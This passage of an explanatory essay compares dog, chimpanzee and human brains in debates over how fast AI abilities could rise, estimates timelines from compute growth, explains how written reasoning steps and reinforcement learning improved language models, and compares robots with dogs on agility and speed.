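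Yudkowsky admits that the fourfold increase in brain size is weak evidence of what size would achieve without a change of design. But he thinks it rules out the pessimistic view that small gains in intelligence always require enormous increases in hardware, since human ancestors didn't need brains a hundred times as large. The neuron counts strengthen this point a little, since humans differ from chimpanzees even less in cortical neurons than in brain size.

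Yudkowsky also takes seriously the objection that a civilisation achieved the Moon landing. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and share what they know. If the decisive change was the ability to accumulate knowledge, humans have already made it, and AI wouldn't produce the same gain again. He replies that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. He adds that people may have gained only a small part of the benefit of sharing, since they can't copy a skill perfectly to someone else.

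But he also acknowledges the counterargument that going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little might bring most of the benefit, and perfect copying might then add much less. He doesn't settle the question, though he finds it hard to believe that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold.

### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, answered in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which Richard Ngo (2020) quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano's argument has four steps:

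1. A chimpanzee's success in life depends very little on designing technology, doing science or building up culture.
2. Simple changes that would greatly improve these abilities could therefore go unused for a long time.
3. When the abilities began to matter, evolution made the changes quickly. Progress looks abrupt if we measure technology, even if it was steady in whatever evolution had been selecting for.
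4. AI developers want useful systems throughout, so they should adopt such changes as they go, and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

A manufacturer that had always tuned its engines for quietness might likewise double their power within a year of making power a goal. The sudden improvement would be due more to the new goal than to anything about engines. Christiano adds that evolution can't look ahead, and that it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a lot.

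He also gave a checkable definition of gradual takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's gradual takeoff would be extraordinary by historical standards.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepted the essay's point that evolution wasn't trying to produce engineers, but he didn't think this explained away the jump from apes to humans. Selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes. The resulting brain was good at chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, and could also build a nuclear plant. So a small addition to a chimpanzee-like design can produce many abilities at once, whatever the addition was originally for.

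Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. He gave an example of how someone might build a general AI by combining perception, imagination, a library of concepts, and memory for events and skills, all of which he thought chimpanzees have, and then adding "some reflection". Minsky had proposed nearly the same thing in 1990, with goal management instead of reflection.

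Yudkowsky and Christiano are partly arguing about different things. If Yudkowsky is right, a small and powerful change exists, but developers could find it early or late. Christiano expects them to find general-purpose abilities early, while their systems are still weaker than humans in other ways, because such abilities are so useful. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true". He denied only that years must then pass before the weak system becomes dangerous, since its owners could give it a hundred times more computing power.

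Ngo doubts that developers will be so thorough. He gives only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AI systems, and he cites the neglect of neural networks after Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*. He also gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. A reader commenting under the question *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* objects that such changes must have existed, or humans could not have evolved. The reader thinks the real question is whether AI developers would miss them.

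One of Ngo's explanations for the lack of advanced culture in other animals is a threshold in how accurately they copy skills. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first failure comes on average at the tenth copy, compared with the twentieth at 95%. A slight improvement in memory or attention can therefore double how long a skill survives, and culture might suddenly become worth having. If this happened, the human jump came from a quantitative change in the brain, but AI could still have its own thresholds.

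Late discoveries could also cause bigger jumps than early ones. Suppose an undiscovered method of managing goals would double the usefulness of a small model but multiply that of a very large one by a hundred. Developers who found it late would get the hundredfold gain at once, instead of a modest improvement followed by steady growth. Ngo thinks ideas and computing power may now multiply each other in roughly this way. But he also notes that people can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities, so an incomplete system can earn money, whereas an incomplete animal usually dies. This favours Christiano's prediction of smoother progress.

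Quintin Pope objects more broadly to the analogy with evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that humans leapt ahead for reasons peculiar to evolution, so their leap doesn't show that AI will make a "sharp left turn", meaning a sudden, general leap in what it can do. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, because its genes don't record it. Humans avoided much of this loss by passing on what they learned through culture. Developers already keep what a model learns in training, so they can't get the same gain by starting to keep it.

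### One learning design for all mammals

Jacob Cannell, a programmer, holds a view much closer to Nagle's. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), he favours the theory that genes supply a general method of learning, a system of rewards, a rough initial layout and a few simple circuits. On this theory, the animal learns all its important mental procedures during its life. He contrasts it with the theory that evolution built many specialised programs for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates.

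Cannell relies partly on an experiment from 2000 in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That part developed the edge-detecting cells typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Some blind people have learned to find their way by the echoes of clicks, and they process the echoes largely in cortex that sighted people use for vision. So cortex is very adaptable, as Mountcastle's theory of repeated columns would suggest. But these cases involve the senses, so they don't establish that a ferret's cortex could learn everything a human's can.

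He also argues that the genome is too short to specify every connection in a brain of billions of neurons, though it can for a brain of a thousand, so genes have to describe modules and repeat a simple pattern within each. A large module needs no more instructions than a small one. This fits Nagle's argument well, though a short set of instructions could also add a new connection between modules.

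The part of Cannell's theory most interesting for Minsky's side is its account of the *basal ganglia*, clusters of neurons beneath the cortex. Cannell compares them to a computer's central processor and thinks they learn to route information between cortical modules. Dogs have basal ganglia too. If he is right, all mammals have something like Minsky's management level, and humans differ in how much cortex it directs and what it has learned to do.

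In later online arguments, Cannell attributed the rest of the difference to brain size, culture and the total amount of training. Other animals learn from roughly one lifetime of experience, while a person also learns from the experience of earlier generations. He thinks a human brain raised by animals would produce just a smart animal. He accepts that the shift to learning from earlier generations was abrupt but says it can happen only once.

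His opponents reply that a general learner may learn procedures of very different kinds. For example, a child can memorise particular sums or learn to carry digits, which lets her add numbers of any length. They think that the human brain, with enough size and the right training, began to learn a general procedure for reasoning that other brains never learn. The adult mind would then contain a new algorithm even if the genes added nothing new.

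Cannell answers that people learn addition by combining a small memorised table with a short procedure, and that a general learner discovers such procedures as it grows. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that enlarging a brain could produce a new algorithm, much as Rodriguez and Granger suggested with their stacks. If so, an engineer would have to supply the size and the training but wouldn't have to invent the algorithm.

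Another critic mentioned an experiment in which researchers gave mice human *glial* cells, which support neurons, and the mice learned several tasks faster. This poses a problem for the claim that human brains differ from other brains only in size, because the mice gained no human neurons. Cannell admitted that he wouldn't have predicted the result. He suspected that the cells also use more energy, which might make them a net disadvantage for a mouse.

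### Sutskever's chart

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, accepted an award at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver on 13 December 2024, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024) reports. He told the audience that *pre-training*, in which a model learns from large amounts of existing text, would end because there is only one internet to learn from. He then showed a chart of brain mass against body mass. According to *An observation on self-play*, animals in general follow one straight line on the chart, and human ancestors follow a steeper one.

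Sutskever saw this as a precedent, "an example of biology figuring out some kind of different scaling" (partial transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*). According to Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*, he concluded that AI might similarly need a new way to scale.

Both axes of such a chart are logarithmic, so a slope of *b* means that brain mass grows in proportion to body mass raised to the power *b*. With a slope of 0.75, which is typical of mammals, an animal with a 50% heavier body has a brain about 36% heavier. If the brain tripled over the same increase in body mass, the slope would be about 2.7.

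The large difference in slope is weak evidence of a new design. The chart plots brain mass, not ability. Herculano-Houzel's counts suggest that human brains gain neurons with size by roughly the same rule as other primate brains, so the steep line may only mean that our ancestors had more of the same kind of brain tissue for their body size. The chart is also hard to apply to AI systems, which have nothing that clearly corresponds to a body.

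In a 2017 talk, Sutskever suggested that human brains grew rapidly because, once the main threat to people was other people, being slightly cleverer than one's neighbours brought a large advantage. He joked that at least one scientific paper supported this idea. If he is right, this supports Christiano's view, because the rapid growth followed a change in what selection rewarded. Sutskever's proposed equivalent for AI was *self-play*, in which systems learn by competing against one another.

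### From neurons to years

Nagle never said how long the step from a dog-level machine to a human-level one would take. If he was right that only quantity matters, we can roughly estimate the time by combining the neuron counts with the growth of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations developers use to train a model.

*Trends in AI*, a page that the research group Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, puts this growth at a factor of 5 a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. The group's earlier analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, recommended a figure of 4 to 5.

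If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it takes ln *r* / ln *g* years to grow by a factor of *r*. A human cortex has about 30 times as many neurons as a dog's. If the compute needed grows in proportion to the number of neurons, *r* is 30, and at the current rate the increase takes 3.40 / 1.61, or 2.1 years.

But a larger model may also need more training. The number of operations is roughly proportional to the network's size times the number of training examples. If the examples have to increase in step with size, *r* is 30 × 30, or 900, and the wait doubles to 4.2 years. At 4.5 times a year, the middle of the older estimate, the wait is 2.3 years if only size increases and 4.5 years if the examples increase too. Dogs take perhaps two years to grow up and people about twenty, so if training time followed the same ratio, a machine 30 times as large would train ten times as long and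 need 300 times the compute, which is between the other two values of *r*.

The growth rate makes a bigger difference than the choice between these cases:

| Compute needed | At 5 times a year | At 2.5 times a year | At 1.49 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 years | 8.5 years |
| 300 times | 3.5 years | 6.2 years | 14.3 years |
| 900 times | 4.2 years | 7.4 years | 17.1 years |

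The middle column uses growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which Epoch AI says has slowed to 2.5 times a year from about 6 times in 2023. Training compute can outpace the supply of chips only while the biggest runs take a growing share of the chips or keep getting longer. Longer runs have helped so far, but Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months by around 2027. The last column assumes that spending stays constant and developers benefit only from cheaper computing.

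By comparison, the uncertainty in the neuron counts hardly matters. A ratio of 16 instead of 30 shortens the first wait to 1.7 years, and a ratio of 38 lengthens it to 2.3. The assumptions behind the calculation are much less secure:

| Assumption | If it is wrong | Does Minsky's reply remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The dog-level machine works enough like a mammal's brain | The ratio of 30 doesn't apply to it | No |
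| The ratio of cortical neurons equals the ratio of model sizes | Each doubling of the compute needed adds about 5 months | No |
| Compute needs to grow only with size or its square | The wait could be much longer | Partly, since he expected large uniform networks to fail |
| The dog-level machine already uses the largest affordable training run | Developers could enlarge it at once | No |
| Compute keeps growing at 5 times a year | The wait could exceed 15 years | No |
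| The larger machine gets suitable experience, including human culture | It may learn little more than a dog does | No |
| The same design reaches human abilities when enlarged | No amount of compute is enough | Yes |

Without the last assumption, the calculation gives only the time needed to enlarge the machine. Developers would also have to find whatever control it lacks, and we can't estimate from neuron counts how long that would take. If it took thirty years, they may by then have far more compute than they need, and enlarging the machine might add no delay.

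In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called it "entirely pointless" to predict AI from a graph of computing power, because every better algorithm changes how much hardware an ability requires. His objection applies to any precise date, including Moravec's. But it looks too strong as a general verdict, since Epoch AI finds that training with more compute, power and data has consistently produced better models.

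Sutskever is less confident that more compute will be enough. In an interview discussed in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he said that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform AI. A hundredfold increase is more than the calculation requires if compute grows in proportion to size, but less than it requires if compute grows with the square of size. The same article criticises Sutskever for treating an artificial neuron as equivalent to a biological one. The calculation relies on a weaker assumption of this kind, because it uses only the ratio between two brains.

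### A short distance and a sudden crossing

Nagle claimed that the distance from dog-level to human-level AI is short. Yudkowsky used chimpanzees mainly to argue that the crossing could be sudden, with abilities rising so steeply that developers would have little warning from earlier systems. Either claim could be true without the other. Developers might cross a short distance gradually if they enlarge a dog-level machine a little every few months. They could also cross a long distance suddenly, if they spend decades looking for a missing control mechanism and then install it in an afternoon.

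The apparent size of the gap also depends on how we measure it. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander (2017) uses encephalisation quotients of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is the larger one as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (five units against two). We can't tell from these numbers which method is right for intelligence, and the quotient is a poor guide to intelligence anyway.

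Alexander also discusses Yudkowsky's suggestion that AI might go from an average person's level to Einstein's almost overnight, since the two brains are so alike. But according to Katja Grace, chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. This is good evidence that people vary widely at chess, but chess is a single skill, and a program that acquired a general ability could improve at many tasks at once.

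AI progress might look sudden even if machines grow at a steady rate. In the simplest version of the calculation, a dog-level machine needs 14 times the compute to match a chimpanzee's neuron count, which takes about 1.6 years. The human averages are only 1.4 to 2.2 times the chimpanzee's count, so reaching them takes another two and a half to six months. If most of what distinguishes people from dogs appears in that last stretch, observers would see modest progress and then a leap.

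Recent AI progress provides some evidence of how a change of method affects its pace. The first *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for older kinds of models. The new method apparently more than doubled the rate of progress, as Minsky or Yudkowsky might have expected, but the scores then rose in a straight line, which is closer to Christiano's prediction. However, a combined index can hide a jump on a single test, and its points aren't natural units of ability.

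Gradual progress can also be very fast. In Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, which Alexander describes in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Christiano himself gives a more abrupt, "fast" takeoff a chance of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

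Yudkowsky thinks regulation and slow adoption will keep the effects of AI out of economic statistics until very late, so he and Christiano could agree about what machines can do and still disagree about growth. If the step from dog level to human level takes only two years, the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition would probably have to start with machines that bring in a great deal of money but can't yet do everything a dog can.

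## Working memory and control in language models

Minsky thought that a slightly better way of storing unfinished work could make a brain far more useful. Language models have changed in a similar way since 2022. Researchers got them to write out intermediate steps before answering, and later trained them to manage those steps. Their mathematics scores rose several-fold, although the networks were no bigger.

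### The same number of layers for every word

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, neural networks that predict the next *token* of a text, which is a word or a piece of one. The text passes through a fixed number of layers, no matter how hard the next token is to predict. In each layer, *attention* lets every position in the text draw information from earlier positions. The last layer produces a token, the model adds it to the text, and the longer text goes through the same layers to produce the next token.

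Suppose a model has to multiply 347 by 286 and write the answer immediately, one digit at a time. The answer is 99,242, which starts with 9, but 350 × 286 is 100,100, which starts with 1. The layers therefore have to do nearly the whole multiplication, including the carrying, before the model writes anything.

If the model can write out its work first, no single step is difficult:

1. 347 × 6: 7 × 6 is 42, so write 2 and carry 4. Then 4 × 6 + 4 is 28, so write 8 and carry 2. Then 3 × 6 + 2 is 20. The result is 2,082.
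2. 347 × 80 is 27,760, by the same method.
3. 347 × 200 is 69,400.
4. 2,082 + 27,760 is 29,842.
5. 29,842 + 69,400 is 99,242.

The model leaves the 2,082 in the text while it works on something else, and attention retrieves the number in step 4. Minsky feared that later stages in a uniform network would overwrite earlier results, but here each result has its own place in the text, so they don't.

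A large network can learn to multiply short numbers within its layers, without writing out the steps. In theory, a circuit with a fixed number of layers can multiply numbers of any length if it is wide enough. Multiplication therefore illustrates how written steps help a model without proving that the model needs them.

### Problems that need written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems a transformer can solve depending on how much it writes before answering. One of their examples is imitating a *finite-state machine*, a device with a fixed number of states that changes state with each symbol it reads. Tracking five different balls under five cups through a long series of swaps is one such task. A transformer that answers immediately will fail once the series is long enough, however good its training.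 If it writes down the arrangement after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time.

| Written steps for a problem of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that suit a shallow circuit, which excludes some finite-state machines |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at most |
| In proportion to *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can do |
| *n* raised to some fixed power | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is also a fixed power of *n* |

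Merrill and Sabharwal proved the results in the last two rows by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, writing one word for each step the machine takes. The transformer uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote at a given place on its tape. A transformer that writes out its steps can therefore imitate Turing's universal machine, Minsky's example from 2005, for as long as it has room to write.

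These proofs use an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard design, and the claims about what a transformer can't do without steps rely on standard conjectures in complexity theory. Merrill and Sabharwal showed only that suitable connection strengths exist, and training may not find them.

Nagle's remedy, a bigger network, would work too, up to a point. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes how Li and colleagues showed that a network with a fixed number of layers can solve step-by-step problems if it writes out the steps. Without written steps, these problems would need proportionally more layers, so an engineer who relied on size alone would have to build a deeper network for every longer problem.

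### A technique that helped only large models

The practical discovery came before most of this theory. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues showed that large language models could add numbers of up to ten digits by writing intermediate steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to problems in ordinary language. They put eight solved examples in front of each question, without retraining the models. The examples gave only the answers in one condition and included the reasoning in the other.

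These are the percentages of school-level word problems that two families of Google models solved:

| Model | Parameters (adjustable connection strengths) | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Written steps slightly lowered the smallest PaLM model's score. Making the model almost 70 times as large raised its score by 13 points without written steps. Both changes together raised it by 52 points, far more than the sum of their separate effects. Minsky similarly suggested that some change made extra brain tissue useful "instead of a handicap", although PaLM's extra size was already somewhat useful without written steps.

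Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters, but the 62-billion model had already tripled its score. Their analysis of that model's mistakes suggests that greater size helped by making the written steps more accurate, since writing out steps is not much use when the steps are wrong. In a problem about how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, the 62-billion model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest model first converted the feet to inches and got 8.

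The gain apparently came from what the model wrote and from being able to use it in the answer, as one would expect if the text serves as a memory. Writing more words also gives a model more computation, because it passes through its layers more often. To test whether this explained the gain, Wei and colleagues had the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model write a row of dots before its answer. It solved 6.4% of the problems, about the same as with no steps. Reasoning written after the answer didn't help either.

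The steps also helped with problems longer than the examples. The task was to join the last letters of the words in a name, and all the examples had two words. The largest PaLM model got 95% right with three words and 63% with four. It had evidently picked up a procedure it could repeat, though not reliably.

### Training a model to manage its steps

Solved examples can show a model how to lay out its work, but they don't train it to notice a mistake or give up on a bad approach. Developers have trained models to do this with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and a program strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained this way. It solved 74% of the problems in that year's AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for high-school students, while the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%.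 OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each problem. But OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether the two models were built from the same base model, so some of the gain might have another cause.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a cleaner comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a *base model*, one that had learned only to continue existing text, and trained it by reinforcement learning without showing it any worked solutions. The training repeated four steps:

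1. The model wrote 16 answers to a question.
2. A program marked each final answer right or wrong. It also checked that the model had kept its reasoning separate from its answer.
3. The program compared each mark with the group's average and divided the difference by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers were right, for instance, each right answer scored about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
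4. It adjusted the connections to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of the 2024 AIME problems on a single try, up from 15.6% at the start of training. It had 671 billion parameters throughout. During training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning, although nobody had told the model to check its work.

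Part of the gain came from allowing longer answers. After about 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both scores and answer length jumped. The word "wait", previously rare, also became much more common from about step 8,000. DeepSeek treats this as a stage in the model's development, but the higher limit may have contributed. As in apes, it is hard to separate control from the size of working memory.

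Control clearly mattered, though. The finished R1 model used fewer than 100 tokens on 1 + 1, fewer than 7,000 on the easier problems from a set of mathematics contests and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens on the same contests and solved 24.7% of the problems, against 61.8% for R1. On the AIME, letting GPT-4o answer 64 times and taking the most common answer raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A model can go back and correct an earlier line within one long attempt, but not across separate attempts.

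Model size again mattered at first, but it wasn't a fixed limit. DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. But *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports substantial gains in most of its experiments on ten base models, the smallest with only half a billion parameters, after adjustments to the rewards and the difficulty of the questions.

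Small models can also learn from a large model's written solutions, a method called *distillation*. DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning. One with 1.5 billion parameters then solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, three times GPT-4o's score. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% after its own reinforcement learning but 72.6% after distillation. It seems to take a larger model to discover good reasoning habits than to use them. This helps an engineer in Nagle's position, since someone only has to make the discovery once.

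### New abilities or old ones?

Reinforcement learning may not have added any ability, because in every group of 16 answers the program can strengthen only what the model has already written. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on one try, it succeeds at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a model that is right only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries.

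On the first try, the trained models did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 tries. Yue and colleagues read a base model's reasoning for the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. As training went on, the models became more reliable but solved a narrower range of problems.

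*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model. After training, the model solved 29 problems it had previously got wrong, but the base model also solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. Much of the early improvement was in presenting answers in the required format, although a further 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30% to about 41%.

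The opposing side thinks that using old abilities better can amount to gaining a new one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at small subtasks it can already do, which lets it complete chains of reasoning that the base model never produces. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. Although it can usually do each step, it would complete the whole chain only about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 tries would almost never be enough. If training raised its accuracy to 98% per step, it would succeed more than a third of the time.

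The answer also depends on what counts as an ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion as solving at least one problem that the base model couldn't solve in any number of tries. Read literally, this definition makes expansion almost impossible, because a model that gives every word some chance of appearing will eventually write any solution. Yue and colleagues avoid this problem by using a practical number of tries, but their result then depends on the number they choose.

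Researchers agree that a model learns nothing when all 16 of its answers are wrong, because they all get the same mark. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four training methods on a search problem that its base model never solved. All four failed, including three designed for such cases. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a *curriculum*, which leads up to hard problems through easier ones, can take a model past its base model's limits. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the general question of whether training can do this unresolved. It suggests that training mostly sharpens what already works but may produce new behaviour near the edge of a model's competence.

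Yue and colleagues' findings count only against the idea that training adds a new operation. They don't undermine Minsky's reply to Nagle, which was mainly about how a brain manages the processes it already has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work showing that base models can already backtrack and check their answers, and that reasoning models mainly learn when to do so. Its title describes the gain as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", which is very close to a small change at the management level.

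This also gives Nagle's view some support, since the base model learned to backtrack during ordinary pre-training, without a designer adding a part for it. But the model learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including worked solutions in which people check their steps and start again, so we can't conclude that a network of the same size would have developed these habits from a dog's experience.

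### Plans, task lists and notes

Wei and colleagues also tested an early form of planning. Someone asks a robot for a snack that isn't a fruit, and the model must list the robot's actions: find the energy bar, pick it up, find the person, hand it over. The largest PaLM model produced a correct plan 81% of the time when it answered directly and 92% when it first wrote a sentence of reasoning.

The AI *agents* of 2026 use the same idea on much longer jobs. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can write a plan, keep a task list, tick off items as they go and save notes in files. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*, so on a long job the software replaces older parts with a summary. The agent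 can then reread its notes to recover details the summary left out.

A task list can serve the same purpose as Minsky's tree of subgoals. To get the medicine from the locked cabinet, an agent might write "get medicine", "open cabinet", "get key" and "go to car", each indented under the one before. When the agent reaches the car, the list still shows why it went there. When several agents share a job, one often assigns subtasks to the others and reads only their reports, much as Minsky's managers have to rely on summaries.

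A stack automatically brings back the most recent unfinished task, but an agent with a task list has to read the list and decide what to do next. It may skip an item or tick off something it hasn't finished. The software for keeping the list is simple. Most of the skill comes from the model's training, so a weak model would still manage its goals badly with an excellent task list.

### More like paper than memory

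A model's context differs greatly from a brain's working memory. People can hold only a few items in mind, while R1-Zero could write tens of thousands of tokens and refer back to any of them. The text doesn't fade, and it records the exact order of events, which bonobos and pigeons find very difficult to remember. A transformer also keeps the internal results it computed at each earlier position, so some of the information it stores never appears in the text.

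Written reasoning is closer to arithmetic on paper. Most people can't multiply 347 by 286 in their heads, but they can learn to do it on paper with the brains they already have. If this is the right comparison, the improvement in language models resembles a cultural invention more than the biological change Minsky expected in human ancestors. Distillation also fits the comparison, because the smaller models learned from another model's written solutions.

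But the comparison can't rest on culture alone, since a dog given writing materials couldn't use them. Using written notes requires understanding them, remembering to consult them and knowing what to do next. The small models that got worse when they wrote out their steps could produce notes but didn't have enough of these other abilities to benefit from them.

### How small was the change?

Minsky was right that a machine's size can be a poor guide to what it can do. Training in reasoning multiplied DeepSeek's AIME score by about five without adding any parameters. He was less right in expecting large uniform networks to fail on larger problems unless something compensated. Transformers are fairly uniform, repeating the same kind of layer many times, and PaLM improved with size even without written steps. Engineers also did not have to add a separate symbolic system to supervise the network.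 Language models had always read back their own words, so engineers used that text as a store, and the models learned to manage it through training.

Nagle was wrong if he meant that size alone is enough, at least at the sizes anyone has built. But his estimate of the engineering effort was fairly accurate. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training the base model took 2,664,000 hours of graphics-chip time. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 101,000 hours on the same kind of chip, about 4% as much. Preparing the base model to handle longer texts took slightly more, 119,000 hours.

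These figures leave out failed experiments and the years researchers spent looking for the method. Wei and colleagues published their technique in January 2022 and OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, so going from a useful store to trained control took less than three years. That is a short time for such an important change, but several laboratories were working on the problem and large models were already available. The same idea would have achieved little in 1990, when no network was big enough to benefit.

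None of this quite tests Nagle's prediction, which was about a machine with the abilities of a dog. The base models could write essays and computer programs before they learned to manage their reasoning, but they couldn't walk across a room as a dog can.

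## Machines compared with dogs

By December 2026, AI had helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but no machine had a dog's whole range of abilities. This differs from the order in Nagle's argument, in which AI would reach the level of a dog first and that of a human soon afterwards. Machines have also progressed unevenly at the things dogs do. They now run well, but they still don't reliably understand what is going on around them.

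### A dog agility course for robots

*Barkour* (2023), by Caluwaerts, Iscen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a robot obstacle course modelled on dog agility competitions and set in a square five metres on each side. The robot leaves a table, weaves through a row of poles, climbs over a steep A-shaped ramp, jumps a board half a metre long and finishes on another table. It starts with a score of 1 and loses 0.1 for each obstacle it fails or skips and 0.01 for each full second over 10.64 seconds. Two small dogs, a dachshund and a Pomeranian-Chihuahua cross, ran the same course after some practice.

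| Runner | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that switches between three specialised programs | 24.6 seconds | 0.77 |
| Robot with one program for the whole course | 25.8 seconds | 0.73 |
| Small dogs | 9.0 seconds | 1.00 |

The dogs never failed an obstacle. In 71 runs with the specialised programs, the robot fell or tipped over 6 times and touched the jump board 40 times, which leaves 25 clean runs. The robot's average time was 2.7 times the dogs' time. Caluwaerts and colleagues summarise the result as half the speed of a dog, which is closer to the robot's better runs. The scoring also penalises slow runs only lightly, since a robot that finishes 14 seconds over the limit loses 0.14 points.

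The dogs had to see the course for themselves, while the robot had a lot of help. Engineers placed waypoints around the obstacles, a motion-capture system in the room gave the robot its exact position, and a separate computer did the calculations. But some of the dogs' lead came from their bodies. The robot was wide and had a stiff back, so it had to turn sideways to fit between the last poles, and it spent more than 9 seconds on a section that dogs finish in under 4. *Evaluation of an Actuated Spine in Agile Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reports that a movable spine makes a four-legged robot more agile at high speed, on stairs and slopes, and over obstacles. Race times therefore depend on bodies as well as control, and Nagle and Minsky were arguing only about control.

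Robots have become much faster since 2023. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the four-legged BP2 reached 10.74 metres a second outdoors and ran 100 metres in 12.2 seconds. BP2 weighs 36 kilograms, about as much as a large dog. The paper also gives a formula that other researchers had fitted to the top speeds of 171 mammal species, which predicts about 16.6 metres a second for an animal of that weight. BP2 therefore reaches about two-thirds of the top speed of a typical mammal its size.

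The improvement came more from design than from stronger motors. Motors already produce more power for their weight than muscle does. Engineers usually make a robot's legs as light as possible, but Tao and colleagues noticed that cheetahs and greyhounds have heavy legs. They calculated that the swing of each leg can help drive the others through the body. At one point in the stride, the hip needs about 2.5 times the turning force its motor can supply, and the motion of the other parts provides the rest.

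Two-legged robots have gone faster still. One ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in Beijing in August 2026, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). The human record is 9.58 seconds. But stopping safely, which a dog also needs to do, was the hardest part for these sprinters, according to TechRadar's *Humanoid robots are breaking our world records at the Robot Games*. Endurance has improved too. A robot dog called Raibo2 finished a marathon in 4 hours and 20 minutes on one battery charge, according to Krywko's *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*.

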